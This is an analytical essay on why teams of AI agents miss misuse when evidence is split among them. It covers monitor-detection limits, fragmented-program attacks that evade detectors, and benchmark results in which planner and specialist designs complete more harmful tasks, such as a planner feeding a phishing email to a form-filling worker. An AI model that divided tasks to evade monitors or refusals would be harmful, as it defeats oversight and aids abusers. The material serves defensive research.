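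Disclosing facts may also not help if agents then give them too little weight. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks. In its experiments with groups of four agents, labels showing which members held a fact were enough to make the deciding model favour widely held facts. The paper also cites a study of human groups in which an AI facilitator got people to share more, but their decisions did not improve. A bias towards widely held facts is a serious weakness for recognising misuse, because the decisive fact may well be one that a single worker found by accident.

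An agent can also reach the right answer and not share it. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gave a private estimate, a public answer, and the number of any document it wanted to show the others. The researchers could therefore see when agents privately disagreed with the majority but went along with it in public. Discussion was less useful when agents did this. Diffusion of responsibility can also keep an agent quiet, but that concerns what agents do after they notice a problem.

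### Structural secrecy at NASA

Members of a discussion group can all hear one another, but in a large organisation most people who hold part of the evidence never meet, and their findings reach decision-makers through reports. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the hours before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, warned that cold could affect the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping between the booster's segments. They advised against launching below 53°F. Under pressure from NASA, the company's managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

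The seals had shown damage on earlier flights. Vaughan asked why years of such signs had not stopped the programme, and part of her answer was what she called structural secrecy. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, the division of labour, segmented information, and barriers between work groups and up the hierarchy kept anyone from putting all the evidence together. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, although a summary by a US health agency, AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), adds that groups also tended to keep information to themselves.

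Reporting played a large part in NASA's decision to launch Challenger. Before each flight, engineers' assessments went up through the levels of the Flight Readiness Review. In Vaughan's account, each level received a more condensed version, so senior managers tended to see the conclusion that a risk was acceptable without the mixed data behind it. That conclusion had also shifted over time, because whenever a seal eroded more than expected and the shuttle returned safely, engineers came to regard that much erosion as tolerable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

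Structural secrecy doesn't explain the whole disaster. According to the publisher's description in Chicago Reference's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the managers had all the information before the launch and had heard a warning against it. By that night, people with the authority to stop the flight had the evidence but did not see it as a reason to do so. Vaughan's concept is more convincing as an explanation of the preceding years, when the organisation settled on the interpretation those managers brought to the meeting.

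Vaughan found the same problems in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the external tank struck its wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of the relevant chapter in the official accident report. The Columbia case therefore supports her theory but does not test it independently.

Condensed reports create the same risk in a team of agents. The planner asked the career worker to summarize someone's working life, and a good summary leaves out the court order because it has nothing to do with the person's career. The worker has done its job and the planner has what it asked for, but the fact that could have exposed the pursuer remains in the worker's context, where perhaps no one will read it again.

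### Hutchins's simulated interpreters

Hutchins used a computer simulation to show that more communication is not always better, even though hidden profiles and structural secrecy both seem to call for it.

In *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction*, an extract from *Cognition in the Wild*, Edwin Hutchins describes an interpretation as a set of connected hypotheses. Some hypotheses support one another, and others exclude one another. Evidence makes some of them more or less likely. A good interpretation is consistent with itself and fits the evidence.

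Each simulated person is a small network in which every node stands for a hypothesis. A node's activation represents how strongly that person believes the hypothesis. Positive links connect hypotheses that go together, and negative links connect hypotheses that conflict. Activation spreads along the links until the network settles on one interpretation. Even a single network has a confirmation bias, because an interpretation that becomes active early suppresses competing ones.

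Hutchins then connected several networks, so that one network's belief in a hypothesis could raise or lower another's. He could vary who communicated with whom, when they began, and the strength of the connections, which he called persuasiveness. The networks could also differ in their links, their access to evidence and their initial activation. Without communication, these differences produced a range of interpretations.

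In *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, another extract from the book, Hutchins reports that when the networks communicated more persuasively, they moved faster, and in groups, to one available interpretation or another, and then responded only a little to further evidence. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model*, Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain that networks which communicated from the start developed extreme confirmation bias, usually worse than that of isolated networks, because they were under pressure to agree before the evidence had had much effect.

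A much simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three interpreters think a job is harmless, and a fourth has evidence that pushes it towards "harmful" with a strength of 0.6. If each of the other three pushes it towards "harmless" with a strength of 0.1, the total is only 0.3, and the fourth still votes "harmful". If each pushes with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.9, and it votes "harmless". Its evidence hasn't changed, but the others now see four votes for "harmless" and no dissent.

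Hutchins mentions a related study in which the psychologist Robert Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to describe a suspect they had all seen. Their joint descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained more invented or stereotyped details. The result is consistent with the simulation but does not test it. Smart and colleagues, who built a later model of the same kind, caution that it does not include looking for more information, which people normally do when in doubt.

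In another version, one network decides for the whole group. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*, also from the book, describes what happens when this network receives messages from all the others but they do not communicate with one another. This is close to a planner with isolated workers. The deciding network's interpretation follows the centre of gravity of the others' interpretations and may change as they do. If no messages reach it, the group's decision is one individual's, and the others' search for alternatives is wasted. Hutchins gives the example of a ship collision in which someone in the group had the correct interpretation but it never reached the person in charge.

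A planner that follows the average of its workers' reports would serve a user poorly in some jobs, and in this one it would help a pursuer. Three workers report nothing unusual and one reports a court order, so the average is reassuring. But the court order should outweigh the other three reports, because they contain no evidence that the journey is harmless.

The simulation is consistent with the findings on hidden profiles because the two concern different kinds of message. Hutchins's networks pass on how strongly they believe something, whereas the students with divided information needed to pass on facts. A group can share too many opinions and too few facts, as the students seem to have done when they told each other that they liked candidate B. The exchange that Li and colleagues tested instead puts facts and objections before votes.

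### Knowing who knows what

People who live or work together often don't each need to know everything, because they know whom to ask. One member of a couple may remember the birthdays and the other the bills, and each can use the other's memory as long as both know who remembers which. According to *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues Giuliano and Hertel defined this arrangement as a transactive memory system in 1985. In *Transactive Memory* (1987), Wegner presented the idea as a contemporary analysis of the "group mind".

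Wegner later compared such groups with computer networks and described three processes they depend on. Members keep an up-to-date directory of who knows what, send new information to the person responsible for that subject, and use the directory to plan how to find an item. This shared memory can be much larger than any member's own.

Transactive memory, in which people rely on each other to remember different things, takes time to develop and is easy to disturb. In a 1991 experiment, Daniel Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond compared dating couples with pairs of strangers on a memory task. Couples remembered more than strangers when they could divide the material as they liked, but less when the experimenters told each partner which subjects to remember. The assigned division apparently interfered with the one the couples already had.

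Familiarity also helps groups combine clues. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the guilty suspect in a case. When everyone had all the evidence, groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed. When each member had clues that nobody else had, groups containing people who knew one another did best, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to add up opinions. The study didn't measure whether members knew who knew what, so transactive memory is only one possible explanation.

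Agent teams already have a simple directory of which worker has which subtask, because the planner assigned them. Some designs add more. *Consilience* (2026), for example, adds a controller that tracks evidence and repetition in a discussion between agents. Developers can also give a team a shared memory that every agent can search.

But the directory helps only if the planner already has a question. If it wondered whether the traveller had a history with the person, it would know to ask the career worker, but nothing in a request for a timetable prompts that question. The directory also lists what each worker was looking for, not what it happened to find, and a worker found the court order by accident.

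### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The shuttle engineers' and navy navigators' information was divided for practical reasons, and no one intended the mistakes that resulted. A misuser may divide information so that no worker has enough to become suspicious, and may write the innocent explanation that all the workers share. Hidden-profile experiments are closer to misuse, because the experimenters distributed the information to mislead every member.

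A second navigation team with a radar is a good check against accidents, but someone who knows about both checks can try to defeat both. Chance overlap between two workers and a low rate of missed errors in ordinary use therefore give designers only weak assurance against deliberate misuse. Scattered facts still need to be brought together, since no one can judge the court order and the traveller's name jointly until both are in one place. Summaries also remain a risk, even without a clever misuser, because a planner dividing the pursuer's job in the most natural way would separate the two facts.

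Human colleagues differ in training and experience, whereas the agents in a team are often copies of one model. The agents in Hutchins's simulation could differ in their internal links, evidence and starting points. Copies can differ in evidence and starting points, but they have the same internal links, so if one of them doesn't know that a certain pattern of requests is typical of stalking, none of them does. A developer can tell one copy to be sceptical, and it may then question the innocent explanation, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The results of such instructions are also uneven. When Li and colleagues made one agent in four argue against the rest, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, while Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

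Agents can share what they know more completely than people can. People can't write down everything they know before a meeting, and they forget things or think them unimportant. Software can copy an agent's full trace to another agent without relying on the first agent to decide what matters. The near-perfect scores in the last row of the table suggest that this could remove much of the hidden-profile problem. However, the refuge task has only eleven facts, seven shared and four scattered, and all of them bear on the decision. A worker's trace can run to many thousands of words, and the court order might be one sentence in it, so an agent that receives the whole trace could still miss it. Stasser and Titus suspected that even their fully informed students, with 48 items to consider, had more information than they could handle.

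Agents also don't automatically listen in on each other as the navigators did, since an agent receives only what another agent or the software sends it. Designers who want the journey worker to learn about the court order have to create a channel for it in advance, without knowing which fact will matter.

Isolated workers can't hear one another's opinions, which protects them from the kind of early pressure to agree that Hutchins simulated. But if the planner's instructions describe the person as an old friend who would love a surprise visit, the workers' agreement that the job is harmless adds very little to what the planner told them.

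## When no single view contains the evidence

Logicians have an exact way to describe a team that holds all the evidence of misuse even though no member knows the job is harmful. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) applies it to computers that exchange messages over a network. Each computer, like each agent in a team, can act only on the information it started with and what it has observed since.

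### Knowing as ruling out possibilities

A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the question is concerned. In the running example, suppose only two facts matter: whether the person moved away in secret, and whether a court has barred the user from contacting them. Each can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds.

| World | Person moved in secret | Court has barred the user | Who the user might be |
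|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | The pursuer |
| 2 | Yes | No | The court officer |
| 3 | No | Yes | Someone who needs to know where the person is in order to stay away |
| 4 | No | No | An old friend planning a visit |

For simplicity, we assume that the job is harmful only in world 1, which is the actual world. The worker summarising the person's career learns that the person moved away in secret. The worker planning the journey learns that a court has barred the user from contacting them.

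In this logic, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every world consistent with the agent's view. The career worker's view is consistent with only worlds 1 and 2, so the worker knows about the secret move but doesn't know that the job is harmful, because in world 2 the user is a court officer. The journey worker's view is consistent with only worlds 1 and 3, so that worker doesn't know that the job is harmful either. The other two workers have learned neither fact and can't rule out any of the four worlds.

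If the workers pool their views, only the worlds that every worker considers possible remain. Here {1, 2} ∩ {1, 3} = {1}, and in world 1 the job is harmful. The team therefore has distributed knowledge of the harm, although no single worker knows of it. Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge is what a single agent would know if it had every member's view. This is the most that a monitor could conclude with certainty from reading all four traces.

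The result depends on what counts as a view. An agent whose view is its complete history never forgets anything, but one whose view is only its current state can lose knowledge, because two different histories may lead to the same state. The second definition fits an agent that replaces its earlier messages with a summary when its context fills up. If the summary would read the same for the pursuer and the officer, the agent can't tell them apart, even if it could before.

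### From distributed to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses arrange the ways a group can know a fact in levels, each implying those below it. Distributed knowledge is the lowest. At the levels above it, someone in the group knows the fact, then everyone knows it, then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge if every level in this endless series holds.

An old puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then repeatedly asks each of them whether they can prove they are muddy. The first time, both answer no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way. Without the announcement, Alice would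 have learned nothing from Bob's first answer, because she couldn't have been sure that he saw any mud. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped, because neither would have known that the other had been told. Similarly, if software sends a warning to each worker separately, every worker knows of the danger but none knows that the others do.

Common knowledge is necessary when the members of a group must act together or not at all. Suppose two generals can win only by attacking at the same time and must communicate through a messenger whom the enemy might capture. If the first proposes an attack at dawn, he needs confirmation that the second received the message. The second needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that exchanging messages can't create common knowledge when messages may be lost, so the generals can never be sure of attacking together.

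Recognising misuse requires much less: only one agent or monitor has to know that the job is harmful. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that somebody has. Their example is a deadlock, in which computers wait for one another in a circle. Each computer knows only what it is waiting for. An algorithm finds the circle by collecting their states.

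A shared memory could make fact discovery easy. If every agent's knowledge depends only on the contents of one common memory, all the levels of group knowledge coincide, so every agent knows whatever the group knows. But this applies only to what the agents record in that memory.

The logic also unrealistically treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from its view, whether or not the agent has worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) discusses this as the problem of logical omniscience. One response is to treat such knowledge as implicit, and to call it explicit only if the agent is also aware of the proposition. If a monitor has both facts in its context but has never considered whether the job is harmful, it has only implicit knowledge of the harm.

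Certainty is also a demanding standard. If the court might have lifted its order yesterday, the job could be harmless, and strictly speaking nobody knows that it is harmful. Real monitors therefore have to work with probabilities.

### A limit on any single view

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, use a basic result from statistics to bound the performance of a detector that sees only one fragment of a job, such as one message or one agent's output. The detector's recall minus its false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and harmless versions of such fragments.

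The total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. If *P*(*o*) is the chance that a harmful job produces the observation *o*, and *Q*(*o*) is the chance that a harmless job does, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation. Suppose a monitor can see only the type of each subtask. In harmless jobs, 50 per cent of subtasks are research, 30 per cent are timetables and 20 per cent are travel plans. In harmful jobs, the figures are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.1. The monitor's best policy is to flag every travel plan, which gives a recall of 30 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. The gap between these rates is 10 percentage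 points, the largest the limit allows.

The proof is short. Let *f*(*o*) be the probability that the detector flags observation *o*. Its recall is the sum of *f*(*o*)*P*(*o*) over all observations, and its false-positive rate is the sum of *f*(*o*)*Q*(*o*), so the gap between them is

Σ *f*(*o*) [*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)]

The gap is largest when the detector always flags observations that are more likely in harmful jobs and never flags the rest. The gap then equals the total amount by which *P* exceeds *Q* on the flagged observations. Because *P* and *Q* each add up to 1, *P* must fall below *Q* by the same total on the other observations. The gap is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences between *P* and *Q*.

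The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so a more capable model can't exceed the limit. A monitor with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent needs a view in which the distance is at least 0.7. When the pursuer's subtasks are identical to the officer's, the distance is 0.

Hu and Wang also show that the AUC can't exceed ½ + TV − ½TV². When TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595. A high AUC therefore proves that the fragments differ, but an AUC near 0.5 might mean only that the detector is poor.

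Checking every fragment and stopping the job if any looks suspicious raises recall, but mostly because it flags more jobs of every kind. If a monitor flags 5 per cent of harmless fragments, independently of one another, it will flag at least one fragment in 64 per cent of harmless jobs with 20 fragments (1 − 0.95²⁰). A monitor can do better by adding up evidence over many sessions, but only if each fragment carries a little.

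### A worked case with two coins

Two views can be informative together even when each is useless alone. Suppose one worker's output shows whether the person is free in the morning or the evening, and another's shows which of those times the user wants to arrive. In harmless jobs, the two answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be morning or evening. In harmful jobs, they always match, because the pursuer wants to arrive when the person is free.

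| Person free, user arrives | Harmless jobs | Harmful jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, morning | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Morning, evening | 1/4 | 0 |
| Evening, morning | 1/4 | 0 |
| Evening, evening | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A monitor that sees only the arrival time finds "morning" half the time in both kinds of job. The distance is 0, so its recall can't exceed its false-positive rate. The same is true of a monitor that sees only the person's free time. For a monitor that sees both, the two kinds of job differ by 1/4 in each of the four rows. The distance is 1/2, so its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1/2. It can reach that limit by flagging every job where the two times match, which catches all the harmful jobs and flags half of the harmless ones.

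The joint view becomes much more accurate with more pairs. If a job produces *n* independent pairs and the monitor flags it only when all of them match, recall stays at 100 per cent while the false-positive rate falls to 1/2ⁿ, or one harmless job in 1,024 with ten pairs. A monitor that reads only arrival times does no better with a thousand of them than with one.

Condensed handoffs slow this improvement. If there are 20 pairs and the first worker reports only 10 of its 20 answers, the monitor can compare only 10 pairs. Its false-positive rate is then about one in a thousand, instead of the one in a million that the full set would have given. A cleverer summary of the same length would not do better. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (Wu and Watanabe, 2026) cites a theorem by Ahlswede and Csiszár on how quickly false positives can fall when one side sends only a limited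 description of its data. Applied to *n* pairs of coins, a summary with *R* bits per pair, where *R* is at most 1, allows a rate of about 1/2ᴿⁿ in the long run. That rate is for a summary designed to help the monitor, whereas a worker usually writes its summary for some other purpose.

The coin model also leaves out harmless jobs whose answers always match, as the pursuer's do. The court officer's answers always match because the officer, too, wants to arrive when the person is free. If one harmless job in ten is like this, the false-positive rate is 1/10 + (9/10)/2ⁿ, which stays above 10 per cent however many pairs the monitor compares.

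### Testing detectors on divided programs

Hu and Wang tested detectors on a harmful program split among three agents. Each agent produced one fragment, and a final agent combined the fragments and ran the program. The researchers kept the finished program the same and varied how much evidence of it each fragment contained.

Dividing the program into fragments did not by itself defeat a detector. One test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, and its neural detector. When the fragments still contained clues, this detector reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 reading them one at a time. In the hard condition, each fragment looked like ordinary traffic, and the results depended on which input the detector scored.

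| What the detector scored | AUC in the hard condition |
|---|---|
| Each fragment separately | about 0.50 |
| The fragments joined end to end | about 0.50 |
| How the fragments fit together | 1.000 |

The coins show how a detector can fail even when the fragments are joined and it sees everything, as in the second row. Suppose a monitor sees both answers but scores each separately and adds the scores. Its AUC is 0.5 whatever scores it uses, because the evidence is in whether the answers match, and it never compares them. In Hu and Wang's test, the successful view scored whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object. Its result was a perfect 1.000, probably in part because the experiment was tidy and the researchers knew what kind of structure to look for.

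A more realistic detector was trained only on the combined outputs of harmless jobs and gave high scores to anything unusual. Its AUC averaged 0.874 and varied little across four versions of the attack. A detector also trained on other versions of the attack had an AUC of 1.000.

Despite its AUC of 0.874, the detector trained only on harmless jobs caught about 25 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and 6 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. It also relied heavily on how much the combined text resembled program code. When Hu and Wang tested a similar detector on harmless jobs that contained real code, its AUC fell to 0.090, so it nearly always scored the harmless jobs as more suspicious than the attacks.

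### Why seeing everything is not enough

A monitor may have every fragment of an attack and still fail to recognize what they do together. Hu and Wang ran 50 attacks against several monitors, with thresholds set to flag about 5 per cent of harmless jobs. A monitor given all three fragments in their original form blocked none of the attacks. AgentDojo's detector, given the full trace, blocked 10. A monitor given the finished program in readable form blocked all 50.

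The researchers told that last monitor in advance how to recover the readable form, and they present it as an upper limit on what is possible, not as a practical defence. It also blocked every attack when three other models ran the agents, but with 50 attacks per model, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

The researchers also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to work out the hidden program from the fragments without this help. Its reconstructions were good enough to block only 6 of the 50 attacks, and their AUC was 0.521. The model was better at detecting that something was hidden. Before attempting a reconstruction, it had to decide whether the fragments concealed anything, and it answered yes for 76 per cent of the attacks and 34 per cent of the harmless jobs. With a gap of 42 percentage points, a yes is real evidence of an attack, but few companies could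 tolerate a monitor that flags a third of harmless jobs.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to describe this kind of failure. An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could extract them. To a reader who can't break the code, it is worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer. They take the set of prediction methods the observer is able to use, find the best one without the data and the best one with it, and count the improvement as usable information:

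usable information = lowest prediction error without the data − lowest prediction error with it

In standard information theory, processing data can never add information about something else. But it can increase usable information, because decoding a message makes it easier to learn from. Putting the fragments together adds no evidence to the full set, but it can let a monitor use evidence that it couldn't use before.

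A stronger model can't overcome the single-view limit, but it might be better at interpreting the full set of fragments. Hu and Wang's poor results with the full set apply only to the monitors they tested.

Connections between readable traces can be missed even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Suppose the career worker finds a Greek news report that names the former partner in Greek letters, while the journey worker has the same name on a booking in Latin letters. Software that looks for matching text in the two traces will miss the connection unless one name is first converted into the other's alphabet.

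### How far the results extend

The proof applies to any kind of job, but the experiments cover a narrow range. The main ones use three fragments in a single session and one family of data-stealing programs. In a supplementary test with ten fragments, a monitor that read them one at a time caught 90 per cent of the attacks, so the results for three fragments may not hold for other numbers. Hu and Wang do not claim to have tested attackers who adapt fully to the monitor.

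They also never measure the total variation distance directly, but infer from detectors' low scores that the fragments are hard to tell apart. A low score can also mean that the detector missed evidence in the fragments. This happened in the test that produced the 0.874 average, where a general statistical detector reading single fragments scored about 0.5, but one that specifically looked for code scored 1.000 on the same fragments. The AgentDojo result better supports the claim that the fragments themselves had become uninformative, because its detector had caught the easier attacks.

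High scores can also be misleading. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent safety, Hu and Wang built a classifier that used only the length of each trace. It scored 0.940, but fell to chance when harmful and harmless traces had the same length. If a monitor that reads one step at a time scores well, its developer should therefore check what it is responding to.

The largest gap concerns harm that involves no code, such as the pursuer's. When Hu and Wang replaced the program with a harmful instruction in plain language, the detector trained only on harmless jobs scored 0.406, worse than guessing, because it relied on signs of code and the instruction had none.

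In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied a case closer to the running example, in which someone collects private facts from several agents. One agent might know which customer number belongs to which name, another what each customer bought, and a third which illnesses appear in insurance claims. No single answer is sensitive, but the answers together can reveal that a named man with no diagnosis is checking himself for heart disease. The 119 scenarios included harmless combinations as well as harmful ones.

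Agents that judged questions using only their own records blocked 31 to 39 per cent of sensitive questions when they ran on Qwen3-32B or Gemini-2.5-pro. Other agents also had a list of sensitive items and a record of earlier questions, and tried to infer the questioner's goal. They blocked 89 to 97 per cent, but only 53 to 62 per cent of harmless tasks succeeded. In a third setup, agents pooled their records of questions and answers and voted, and one objection was enough to block a question. They blocked 86 to 90 per cent, and 66 to 70 per cent of harmless tasks succeeded.

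Pooling thus did little or nothing to improve blocking, but it spared more of the harmless users. The agents that worked alone did well partly because they had the list of what to protect, so the fragments gave them some information. A team working for the pursuer would have no such list. But that team's two decisive facts are in plain language, and a model with both in its context would need no special method to combine them.

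## What the planning agent and the working agents can recognise

The planner is usually the only agent in a team that reads the user's original request. If the request reveals a harmful purpose, the planner can see it before any worker exists. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, workers often carried out harmful jobs whose purpose they couldn't see, but planners also let through many requests that stated the purpose openly.

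### What each member of the team sees

A planner can refuse at the start, or later, when its workers' results reveal something the request did not. If the pursuer asks for help with a surprise visit, the planner has little reason to refuse at first, but it should stop if a worker's report mentions a court order.

Few language models refuse many harmful tasks after starting work on them. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 375 harmful tasks to agents working alone and recorded when each refusal came. Six of the eight models made almost all their refusals before starting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused 37.9 per cent of the tasks before starting and 1.6 per cent afterwards. GPT-5 made about three-quarters of its refusals after starting. It carried out 14 per cent of the harmful steps on average, compared with 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A planner that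 reads its workers' results could also reconsider partway through a task, but these figures suggest that many models would not.

A worker usually starts with only the planner's description of its subtask. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code describes one exception, a fork, which inherits the whole conversation and so has the same information as the planner. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) does not include the reason for the job in its list of what an ordinary worker's prompt should contain.

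A reviewer sees a finished piece of work, but its instructions may concern only quality. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-writing team with a reviewer instructed to check that the code matched the specification, had all its features and contained no logic errors. In one transcript, the team wrote a program that floods another computer with network traffic. The reviewer confirmed that the program was correctly structured and would stop when it should. It had evidence of the program's purpose in its context, but its instructions did not mention that purpose.

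The handbook recommends a worker with a fresh context when the user wants an independent judgement. The planner's interpretation then doesn't influence the worker, but the worker also doesn't see the user's request, which may be the best evidence of misuse.

### Two opposed predictions

Dividing a job hides its purpose from the workers, which should make a team refuse less often than a single agent that sees the whole job. But division also gives more agents a chance to recognise misuse, because a harmful job has to get past the planner and each worker.

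If one refusal is enough to stop a job and each of four workers has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing, 59 per cent of jobs will be stopped (1 − 0.8⁴). If dividing the job leaves each worker only a 2 per cent chance, the figure drops to 8 per cent. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the true figures would probably be lower.

The outcome therefore depends on how much of the purpose remains visible in each piece, and on whether an agent that plans and delegates refuses as readily as one that does the job itself.

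### Thirteen designs and four outcomes

Hagag and colleagues tested these predictions by giving the same harmful requests to 13 designs. They adapted three public benchmarks made for single agents. The 100 browser tasks included phishing and fraud, the 44 desktop tasks included harassment and forged identity documents, and the 160 coding tasks were requests for malicious software. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's training.

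One design was a single agent. Three had a planner with one worker, and three had a planner with two, three or four specialists, each with its own tools. In the browser team with four specialists, one could only click, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one opened pages. Two designs changed which agents communicated with each other, and the last four gave agents more memory.

The main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers tested five other models on the browser tasks, but only two of those on the desktop tasks and one on the coding tasks.

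The results fall into four outcomes. In a planning refusal, the system declines during planning, before it takes any action. In an execution refusal, an agent declines after the planner has delegated the work. If no agent refuses, the system may take some harmful actions without finishing, or it may complete the harmful task.

Language models scored the logs. The researchers corrected the errors they found, then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the score in 7 per cent of those they checked. Differences of a few percentage points between designs therefore mean little.

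### From planning refusal to execution refusal

The table gives the results for GPT-4o as percentages of the harmful tasks. It leaves out the tasks that a team began but did not complete.

| Design | Browser: refused in planning | Browser: refused in execution | Browser: completed | Coding: refused in planning | Coding: refused in execution | Coding: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 84.4 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
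| Planner and one worker, general plan | 94.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 53.1 | 11.9 | 14.4 |
| Planner and one worker, detailed plan | 90.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 47.5 | 13.8 | 23.1 |
| Planner and one worker, step by step | 82.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 16.9 | 25.0 |
| Planner and two specialists | 40.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 25.6 |
| Planner and three specialists | 43.0 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 13.8 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| Planner and four specialists | 45.0 | 2.0 | 31.0 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 17.5 |

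On browser tasks, a planner with one worker completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent. The planner refused more often than the single agent did, while the worker refused almost nothing. The benefit therefore seems to have come from making planning a separate stage rather than from the worker acting as an extra check.

A team with two specialists completed 38 per cent of harmful requests, nearly four times the single agent's rate. The planner refused only 40 per cent of the requests, and the specialists refused about 3 per cent of the tasks that reached them. The teams of specialists were also slightly better than the single agent at ordinary browser tasks, so a developer who tested only for ability would see an improvement.

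In one browser task, the user asked for an email in which the sender poses as a supplier and uses a made-up meeting as a pretext to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In the team, the planner wrote the email itself and had the form-filling specialist enter it one field at a time. The planner knew from the request that the meeting was made up, but the specialist saw a polite message about a meeting and had no way of knowing this.

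On coding tasks, much of the refusal moved from the planner to the workers. With two specialists, planning refusal fell from 84.4 to 14.4 per cent, but the specialists refused about 42 per cent of the tasks that reached them. A worker that writes software must be told what the software should do, which probably reveals more than an instruction to click a button. The workers' refusals only partly made up for the drop in the planner's. Combined refusals fell from 86.9 to 50 per cent of tasks, and harmful completion rose from 9.4 to 25.6 per cent.

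Adding specialists lowered harmful completion on coding tasks, to 17.5 per cent with four, but had no clear effect on browser tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that redundancy from the coding specialists' overlapping tools may have made the team safer.

The desktop results provide less evidence about roles, because a team of specialists completed at most two more harmful tasks than one agent did. Harmful completion was 4.5 per cent for the single agent and at most 9.1 per cent for the team.

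### Who communicates with whom

In the teams above, the planner is a hub that all messages pass through. Hagag and colleagues compared this hub with two designs that have no planner. In the chain, each of four specialists passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In the mesh, any specialist can hand work to any other. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
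|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Hub with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The hub was the worst design for browser tasks but the best of the three team designs for coding and desktop tasks. A developer who looked only at the browser results would choose badly for coding.

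Hagag and colleagues think the mesh may have done well on browser tasks because each agent could see the whole goal and refuse on its own. The mesh refused 78 per cent of the tasks in planning, while the hub refused 45 per cent. But the mesh completed only 81 per cent of ordinary browser tasks, compared with 95 per cent or more for the hub and the chain.

In the coding chain, planning refusal fell to 8.1 per cent. The specialists designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order, as human engineers might. The researchers suggest that this sequence made a harmful request look like a legitimate specification to the later agents. That could explain why the later agents continued, but not why the designer refused so rarely, since it came first and presumably worked from the original request.

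### Shared memory

If workers comply only because they can't see the goal, showing them more should make them refuse more often. Hagag and colleagues tested this with the hub and the mesh on all three kinds of task. They gave agents a private memory, that memory plus a record of their own reasoning, or the full history of every agent's actions and reasoning.

The researchers found that more memory consistently reduced harmful completion in only one of the six combinations, increased it in two and had no consistent effect in three. In the coding mesh, completion fell from 20.6 per cent with private memory to 15.0 per cent with shared memory. In the coding hub it rose from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent, and in the desktop mesh from 13.6 to 18.2 per cent. The desktop increase is only two tasks, and the browser results differed by at most two tasks between private and shared memory.

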